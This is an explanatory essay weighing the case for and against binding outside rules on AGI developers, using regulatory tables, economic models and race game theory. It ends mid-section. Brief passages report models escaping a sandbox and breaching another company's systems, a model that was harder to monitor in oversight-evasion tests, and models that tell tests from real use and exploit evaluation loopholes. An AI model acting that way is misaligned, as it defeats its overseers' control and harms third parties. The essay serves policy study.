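# The Case for External Guardrails on Unpredictable Artificial General Intelligence, and the Case Against

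## What counts as an external guardrail, and for which AI

An external guardrail on AI is a limit on a developer that someone outside the company sets, checks or enforces, and that the company cannot drop by itself. A law that obliges a company to hand each new model to outside testers is an external guardrail. A company's own promise to run the same tests is not, however sincerely its leaders mean it. (Engineers also use "guardrail" for the training and filters that make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Those belong to the product, and the company can loosen them when it likes.)

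The argument over such limits centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Nobody can say with confidence what AGI will do or when it will arrive, though some people think it already has. One camp concludes that outside institutions must set binding rules for developers in advance. Others would rely on developers' own commitments, or on general law applied as harms appear.

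### Why the arrival date depends on the definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, following the theory behind most major clinical intelligence tests, and uses adapted human tests to score AI systems out of ten on each. A system that scores the full 100 points is an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

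Those totals are out of date because much stronger models have come out since, but GPT-5's scores still show how a model could meet one definition and not another. GPT-5 took full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. A model with that gap cannot score above 90 on this scale, even if it takes over most office work. A model that scored 100 might still fall short of OpenAI's definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised professional know-how and physical skill, and much paid work requires one or the other.

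A third measure, from Google DeepMind's researchers, compares AI with people skilled at the task. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a system counts as "competent" AGI if it beats the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and as "expert" if it beats nine in ten skilled people.

Well-informed people can look at the same products and give different dates for the arrival of AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A month later Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recalls that two researchers had announced its arrival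 in 2023, arguing that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Brockman didn't define AGI, and the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that there is no generally accepted test that could settle the matter.

A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would probably begin with a lawsuit over whether it had.

### The companies at the frontier

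Rule-writers can avoid that lawsuit by writing rules for a class of models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define "frontier" models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as designing new biological weapons or evading human control. They use "could" because they want rules to apply before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous. As a rough first marker, they suggest a very large amount of computing power in training. The definition excludes narrow systems, such as one that only designs toxic molecules, which they would leave to more targeted law.

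A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Meta also builds such models. In China, Moonshot is close behind or level, depending on the measure. In October 2026, its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

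Few companies train frontier models because training is so expensive. In their own summary of the 2023 paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing alone, and inferred that rules would affect only a handful of rich companies. That holds for training but less well for use, since Moonshot promised to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without Moonshot's permission.

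### Unknown timing and unknown effects

People who call AGI unpredictable may mean that nobody knows when it will come, or that nobody knows what it will do once it exists, including whether criminals will use it for cyberattacks, whether its developer will lose control of it, and how many jobs it will take. People in the debate often conflate these two meanings, but a person can be sure about one and not the other.

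The expected date depends on which threshold is meant. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two thresholds. The first is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They think this will likely come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

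Even someone who could predict both dates perfectly would not know what the effects would be. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra and chose its release date, but it still had to test the model to find out what it could do. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after determining that Astra's hacking ability could reach the "critical" level in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

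Legislators can write a rule for AGI without predicting when it will arrive, by making the rule apply once a model reaches a stated capability. Such a rule works the same way in 2027 as in 2040, provided the legislature passes it in time. Not knowing what effects AGI will have is a harder problem, because legislators have to choose which capabilities to name and may leave out the dangerous one.

### Effects before any release

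AGI could arrive, and begin to have effects, inside a company that has told the public nothing.

One route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. Usage of this term varies too. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and describes the industry as "not there yet". The company's chief executive applies it to the process already under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry.

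The looser sense can be partly measured. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, though people still drove model development. Writing code is only part of research, so the overall pace is a better guide. Lifland and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the loop tightens, less time passes between one model and a much stronger one, which also shortens the lead time between a recognised warning of a danger and the danger itself.

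The other route is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would use the world's most advanced systems internally first. That appears to be ordinary practice. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that seem to have been used internally before release. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and credited it to an unreleased model more capable than Astra. The public learned of that model's ability because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

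Governments mostly depend on such choices. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they cannot reliably determine which systems a company is running internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety protocols. Models can also cause harm before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed environment for experiments, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A rule that covers only what a developer offers to customers would not apply to tests of this kind.

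### From trust to rules

Several arrangements lie between leaving developers alone and forbidding their work. The useful way to compare them is by who sets the limit, who checks it and who can drop it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who checks it | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private intention | The developer's leaders | Nobody outside | The developer, without telling anyone |
| Published safety framework | The developer | Its own staff; outsiders can compare conduct with the text | The developer, by publishing a new version |
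| Joint voluntary commitment | Several developers, sometimes with a government | Whoever the signatories let in | Any signatory, at some cost in reputation |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body under a government agency | The body's inspectors, with the agency above them | The body with the agency's consent; no company alone |
| Disclosure law | The legislature | A regulator, and anyone who reads the disclosures | The legislature |
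| Mandatory outside testing | The legislature, or a regulator it empowers | Government or independent testers | The legislature or that regulator |
| Power to block a model | An agency, case by case, under a statute | The agency | The agency for one model; the legislature for the power itself |
| Prohibition | The legislature, or several states by treaty | Regulators or inspectors | The legislature or the treaty's parties |

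A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It usually consists of if-then commitments, under which the company applies a stated safeguard, or stops, if a model reaches a stated capability. Astra reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, and the company restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI can also rewrite its own texts. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles to replace those of 2018, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported, and he needed nobody's approval to do it.

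Joint commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, add witnesses but no legal penalty. A government's involvement does not by itself add one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, the American review of new models before release is voluntary and, by its own terms, has no power to clear them. Europe had no pre-release check when Astra came out.

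Under supervised self-regulation, a company can no longer opt out. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen calls on Congress to authorise a supervised self-regulatory body for AI that would certify evaluators, set rules and enforce standards. Disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53, require companies to share information but don't restrict what they do. The EU's AI Act also includes a disclosure requirement, a duty to report incidents, which the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines. Mandatory testing goes further by producing information that the developer did not choose to gather, but a bad result doesn't stop the developer unless an agency also has the power to do so. Licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues consider, requires the developer to get the agency's approval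 before proceeding.

The external guardrails in the table therefore start at supervised self-regulation. Embedded evaluators are harder to classify. They are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has committed to having them. Although the assessors are outsiders, Anthropic could end the arrangement, so it remains a voluntary commitment until a law requires it. Amodei has asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

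The table is ordered by how much control over the decision lies outside the company, not by strictness. A developer's own framework can be stricter than a disclosure law, because the framework can include a promise to stop training while the law may require only paperwork.

### Who wants what

Few people hold either extreme. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, call self-regulation an important first step but think it unlikely to be enough, and they warn against both overregulation and delay. Lifland and colleagues are closer to prohibition, but their ideal is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, not a permanent ban.

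Several developers now ask for regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June. By November, Amodei was outlining legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), while rejecting a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses OpenAI's blueprint, which is built around a stronger federal testing centre.

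Developers' requests for regulation are hard to interpret because a leading company can gain from rules it helped to draft. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the firms it was meant to restrain. This danger gives opponents of regulation a reason to distrust the developers' proposals and supporters a reason to want someone else to write them.

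Most of the disagreement is among people who accept some limits but disagree about who should set them. Some think the limits must come from outside the developers and must exist before AGI does. Others would rely on the developers, because they know their models best and can revise a promise faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A third group prefers general law, such as liability for damage, and would address particular harms as they appear. All three positions depend on disputed questions of fact: how well anyone can predict AGI's timing and effects, whether developers keep their promises when doing so is expensive, and whether governments can write rules that work.

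## Why unpredictability is said to require rules in advance

Most people who want binding rules before AGI arrives don't claim to know what it will do. They argue from the fact that nobody knows. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody could undo some of the harms that AGI might cause.
2. The lead time between a clear warning and the harm may be short.
3. Governments need years to build institutions that can write and enforce technical rules.
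4. A guardrail that comes too early costs less than one that comes too late.

If all four premises are true, a government that waits for proof of danger will often act too late, so it should act while the evidence is still limited. The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because the burden of an early guardrail depends on what the guardrail is and on whether anyone learns anything in the extra time it provides.

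### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The argument is older than the present debate about AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British historian of science, wrote that a society can easily steer a technology while it is young, but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design of cars without much trouble, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the problems, but too many other things depend on cars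 for change to be easy.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

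Collingridge worried that the technology would become hard to change, and Bengio and colleagues worry that the rule will too. A bad early law can outlast the reason for it, which weakens the case for acting now and fixing the law later. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, responds by proposing that governments put if-then triggers into their own rules, tied to patterns of incidents as well as to capabilities.

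Collingridge himself thought prediction was hopeless and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes would show up quickly and cost little to correct. He didn't conclude that governments should regulate early. Croy objects that keeping decisions correctable costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing can't tell whether the mistakes will be bad enough to justify the expense, so they have no reason to prefer one path over another.

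The same objection applies to any argument for guardrails that rests on ignorance alone. Its supporters need at least a rough prediction, for example that a system able to do most intellectual work could also do enormous damage. That is much easier to defend than a prediction of when such a system will arrive or a list of its effects.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares Collingridge's dilemma with some forty years of regulating environmental and safety risks and concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than he thought. Regulators often coped with new technologies because the way they caused harm was familiar, as when a factory adopts a new process but the chemistry of its smoke stays the same. Regulators also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where the risks were hard to calculate but a small number of competent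 operators could build in several layers of protection. They did worse with newly discovered ways of causing harm, with risks that depend on how people and politicians respond, and with technologies too diffuse to define.

AGI belongs partly in each group. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the pathogen still spreads in ways that biologists understand, and governments can regulate laboratories and suppliers without forecasting anything about AI. Control is also easier because few companies train frontier models. But there is no comparable experience of a machine evading its operators, and AGI's effects on work or politics depend heavily on how people react.

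### Which harms are permanent

In the UCLA article's success stories, regulators usually lagged behind the pollution and then caught up. The article counts this as success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime. The case for acting first is strongest where regulators would be unable to catch up later.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes the strongest claim that the problem is permanent. He argues that superhuman general AI would be inherently uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict it, and that it would eventually replace humanity. He therefore wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and to require extensive safety guarantees before anyone develops the most capable systems.

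Unpredictability does not by itself make a system uncontrollable. Collingridge considered a system easy to control if its operators could respond to errors quickly and the errors did little damage, and both can be true of a system whose behavior nobody can predict. It is uncertain whether developers could keep both true of AGI. The OpenAI models that escaped their sandbox in 2026 are evidence that confinement can fail, though they don't show that failure is inevitable.

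Smaller claims of permanence are easier to accept. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. Knowledge is also hard to take back. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) treats research as irreversible because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. Dependence can become permanent more gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) suggests that schools might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that the models harm learning.

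But a company can withdraw a product that gives bad advice, and a court can order it to pay for the damage. For harms of that kind, unpredictability gives little reason to regulate in advance.

### The race between warning and law

The second and third premises belong together, because a short lead time matters only if the government's response takes longer. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, and that a law takes three years to pass and come into force. The chance that AGI does not arrive in those three years is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, so the chance that it arrives before the law is about 49 percent.

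If the government could finish the rules in 18 months, the chance of AGI arriving first would fall to about 28 percent. If the rules still took three years but the yearly chance of AGI were only 5 percent, that figure would be about 14 percent. Legislators can't do much about when AGI arrives, but they can make the rules sooner, and this is worth doing even for someone who thinks AGI is fairly distant.

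In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) expect governments to need years to prepare, because they must recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and draft legal powers that are flexible but lawful. They warn that a government that starts only once the risks are unmistakable will probably miss its chance to respond proportionately.

Officials may also waste some of the warning they get, however early it comes, by underestimating how quickly AI is advancing. Winter and Bullock point out that institutions often misjudge exponential trends. The International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25 percent a year.

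The premise is that lead time may be short, and none of this shows that it will be. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 will slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically. If progress slowed, a government could watch for longer. How much a government should do to guard against a short lead time depends on what else it could do with the time.

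### What waiting is worth

Delaying a technology that turns out to be safe deprives people of its benefits for a while. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when delay is still worthwhile. They showed that if a choice is irreversible and better information is on the way, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone with no particular dislike of risk. Economists call this option value.

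Suppose a new AI system is either benign or harmful. If it is benign, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, deploying it causes an irreversible loss of 200. The probability that it is harmful is *p*.

If a government allows deployment now, the expected payoff is 20(1 − *p*) − 200*p*, where *p* is the probability that the system is harmful. If it waits one period and learns in that time whether the system is harmful, it can then allow a benign system and block a harmful one. Waiting gives up one period of benefits but avoids the catastrophe, so the expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*). The two payoffs are equal when *p* is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, and waiting is better when *p* is higher.

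| Probability of harm | Deploy now | Hold and learn which it is | Hold and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.6 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 8% | 2.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 10% | −2.0 | 9.0 | 0 |

When the probability of harm is 5 or 8 percent, deploying now is worth more than never deploying, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Waiting one period is worth even more. Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified this kind of situation. In the example, it lasts until the probability of harm reaches 1/11, or about 9.1 percent, when deploying now is no longer worth more than never deploying.

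The final column shows the case where nobody learns anything from the pause. At 5 percent, the government reaches the second period with the same odds as before and only one period of benefits left. Deploying would then be worth −0.5, so the government never deploys and gets 0 instead of the 9 it could have had.

Real tests fall between these two columns. Suppose a test during the pause never raises a false alarm but catches only some harmful systems. For holding to match immediate deployment, the test would have to catch 95 percent of harmful systems if the probability of harm is 5 percent, but only about 58 percent if the probability is 8 percent.

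A government can therefore justify a pause with a mediocre test if it thinks the danger is fairly likely, but it needs an excellent test if it thinks the danger is remote. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. That weakens both the case for a pause that relies on testing alone and any assurance that a particular system is benign.

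### Whether learning requires deployment

Economists who have built models of AI regulation reach opposite advice largely because they disagree about how people learn of harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time is enough. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. As quiet years pass, people become less worried. A sector should switch once the gain from doing so exceeds

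*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the lasting loss if the sector is stuck),

where *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is how soon it would tend to strike, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman then assume a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear, and that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Under their updating rule, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

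Acemoglu and Lensman reach the seemingly odd conclusion that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage it can do is proportional to its power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. When growth is fast, a short delay also gives up relatively little of the total benefit.

Actual adoption has looked nothing like this schedule. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were already using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. The schedule's main weakness as advice is that it assumes people learn about the danger equally fast whether they use the technology widely or hardly at all. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, but leave that possibility for later work.

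Gans (2024) models that possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody learns anything without adoption.

To put numbers on his set-up, suppose AI yields 10 per period and a harmful version also does 100 of damage per period until people stop using it. Over a single period, adoption makes sense only if the probability of harm is below 10 percent. Over two periods, it makes sense up to about 18 percent, assuming that full adoption in the first period reveals whether the AI is harmful and that the future is not discounted. Between those two thresholds, a planner should go ahead despite expecting a loss in the first period, because the trial shows whether to continue.

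That result changes if adoption is irreversible. Gans compares each case with one in which the planner cannot learn. An "optimistic" planner is one who would adopt AI based on current beliefs.

| How people learn of harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

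Much of the dispute over early guardrails is about which cell of this table AGI belongs in. Gans studied harms such as misinformation, automation and cybersecurity threats, and he noted that fears of catastrophe mostly concern AGI, not the prediction software of the time. His assumption is reasonable for the harms he studied. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives the disruption of education as another example of something hard to assess without real use.

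Full-scale use is a dangerous way to learn about loss of control or biological attacks, since the first clear signal might be the disaster itself. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepted that AI's consequences may be hard to reverse and proposed more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

Gans gives another reason to be sceptical of restrictions in advance in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), which models two competing kinds of a technology whose harms emerge only through use. He finds that making companies liable afterwards often works better than prohibiting one kind beforehand, because liability makes them take account of possible harm without requiring the regulator to guess which kind is dangerous. But he caps the harm at twice the value of a single step of technical improvement, so his result is little guide to harms too large for any company to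 pay for.

### Rules for a regulator who knows less than the developer

A developer may also learn things that it keeps from the regulator. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo suppose that the regulator doesn't know what the developer will discover, how quickly, or whether it will discover anything. They find that the rule with the best worst-case result for the public is a fixed charge for taking part, followed by free experimentation up to a hard quota.

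Below the quota, extra research carries no extra tax, so the tax gives the developer no reason to ignore bad news. If the developer becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which each uneventful month makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue even though the public, with the same information, would prefer to stop. If the harm is rare and enormous, a period without incidents is weak evidence of safety. Under some other rules, including a tax that rises steadily with the amount of research, the public's worst-case losses have no limit.

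The regulator raises or lowers the quota as its own beliefs change, and ignores the developer's assurances. This makes expertise inside government valuable, since a regulator that learns nothing has no basis for relaxing the quota.

The same economists later combined learning through use with learning through time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, show that the best worst-case guarantee then comes from an adjustable cap on how much a developer may scale up in each period. At a slower pace, the developer can still stop if bad news arrives next year, and people also learn from the scaling that does take place. In a version of the model with a finite number of technology levels, this cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would still have reason to follow at every later stage. That matters because developers tend to discount a threat they expect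 the regulator to abandon.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof depends on a regulator that can see how far a technology has gone and can enforce an absolute limit. Governments would therefore need a much better view of internal deployment before setting one. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should choose it, and they don't insist that the time for one has come. They consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from further scaling. They wrote that in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the sandbox escape.

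Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at a simpler procedure. The regulator first decides whether a system can be released to the public immediately or must go through a controlled trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They find that a tax equal to the expected harm can't replace this procedure, because developers hold different beliefs about the risks, which the regulator can't observe.

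In these models, limiting exposure while keeping the power to stop does better than either having no restrictions or imposing a long blanket delay. This result is fairly strong for deployment, where a company can begin with a few users, but weaker for training, because an AI system can do harm before anyone releases it.

### Catastrophes with no upper bound

Option value is easy to calculate when the loss is 200, but much harder when nobody can say how large the loss might be. The economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change in 2009, argued that when people have little experience of extreme outcomes, they should assign them "fat-tailed" probabilities, which shrink only slowly as the outcomes get worse. The worst cases can then dominate the calculation.

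As a simplified example, suppose that a loss of 10 has a probability of one in ten, a loss of 100 has one in a hundred, a loss of 1,000 has one in a thousand, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows with every worse case included. If each tenfold increase in the loss is instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the total settles at about 1.1. Past experience may not show which pattern is correct, because the losses that would distinguish them have hardly ever occurred. Weitzman's result was stronger because he also assumed that each lost unit of income hurts more as people approach ruin. Under his assumptions, society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount for protection unless the analyst puts a bound on the damage.

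William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that the result holds only in special cases, where the probabilities shrink slowly enough and the harm people feel grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the second condition implies that society would give up nearly everything to remove a minuscule chance of extinction. People don't behave like that, and they couldn't do it for every hazard at once.

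Nordhaus's reply refutes the claim that a possible catastrophe justifies unlimited expense, but it doesn't refute Weitzman's more modest point that a calculation using only the most likely outcomes can leave out most of the danger. That point applies to AGI, where there is even less experience to draw on than there is with the climate.

If the possible benefits of AI are unbounded as well as the possible harms, comparing the two can't settle what a government should do. Winter and Bullock doubt that the harms are "more infinite" than the benefits, since a powerful system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that restraint in democracies might not reduce the total danger if authoritarian states kept developing AI.

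### The precautionary principle and the price of acting early

Some advocates of early rules appeal to the precautionary principle. Its strongest form forbids any activity that might endanger health or safety until the people who want to carry it out prove that it is safe. No developer could prove that about AGI today, so this form would amount to a ban on developing it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle, if applied consistently, would forbid every option. It would rule out even the regulation it calls for, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

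The UCLA article puts the eventual deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster at roughly 4,000, and those from coal-fired electricity in the United States at 13,200 in 2010 alone. A country that gave up reactors out of caution and burned coal instead would have chosen the deadlier fuel. Likewise, stopping an AI system that would have sped up medical research could lead to more deaths.

Sunstein's objection defeats the strong principle, but few serious AI proposals depend on that principle. The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. Sunstein defended a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it. This describes loss of control over AGI fairly well, but not most of the everyday harms that people also want AI laws to address.

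The remaining premise, the fourth, is that an early guardrail has smaller drawbacks than a late one. Whether that is true depends on the guardrail. A ban on training gives up all the benefits of the forbidden models and may be hard to reverse. A detailed technical rule gives up less but can end up regulating the wrong technology. Winter and Bullock cite the American law of 1992 on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They oppose bans and licensing at this stage and want governments to spend heavily on expertise, testing and access to information, so that governments can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost and innovation would suffer very little, though the government would have wasted some money if AI progress stalled.

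The fourth premise is easy to accept for measures like these. It is much less certain for Aguirre's caps on computing power. Supporters of the caps have to show that the danger is likely enough, and the time gained useful enough, to outweigh the lost benefits.

But preparation also has a weakness if lead time is short. An agency might discover that a model is dangerous but need a new statute to stop it, and the three-year wait would begin only then. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible legal powers as well as information, but whether this avoids the delay depends on how far those powers go.

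## Why developers' good intentions are said not to be enough

Someone who wants AGI limited in advance could still let its developers set the limits. Developers know their own models best, and some of their leaders openly fear what they are building. Toner (2024), a former OpenAI director, told the US Senate in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent.

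Supporters of external guardrails expect developers' own limits to fail even if Amodei and all his rivals mean well. A sincere developer still has competitors, would bear only a small part of the damage it could cause, and has to judge its own conduct while a great deal of money depends on what it decides.

### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

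A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

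*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* set at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

No team in any of these rows wants a disaster. With two teams, full enmity and no information, each team expects a payoff of 0.25. Each would expect 0.5 if both took full precautions, but neither does, because the other could then win by taking slightly fewer.

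Good intentions can even make the race worse. A developer that sincerely believes its rivals are reckless, or would hand AGI to a dictator, has a moral reason to dread their success. In the model, this dread corresponds to a high value of *e*, which leads to fewer precautions.

The percentages depend on simplifying assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose their precautions once and can't react to a warning, that only the winner's precautions matter, and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster affects all the firms equally. They also assume that every precaution slows a team down, but in reality some safety work makes a product easier to sell, which is part of the case for a "race to the top".

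Researchers using later models disagree about whether developers should know how far along their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge usually adds to the danger, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. That finding counts against disclosure laws. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose work *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The findings probably differ because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose their speed as they go, so each needs to see whether the other is still holding back.

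The other disagreement is about whether a bigger danger makes developers more careful. Fudenberg and Koh found that a high enough risk rules out racing. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect either racer's choice, because it would hit both whoever caused it. That seems right if a developer is sure its rival will take the same gamble anyway. But a developer who thinks its own restraint would lower the total risk has a reason to hold back, and that reason gets stronger as the danger grows.

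### How a penalty changes the choice

The same problem appears in a much smaller game, in which two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are made up.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

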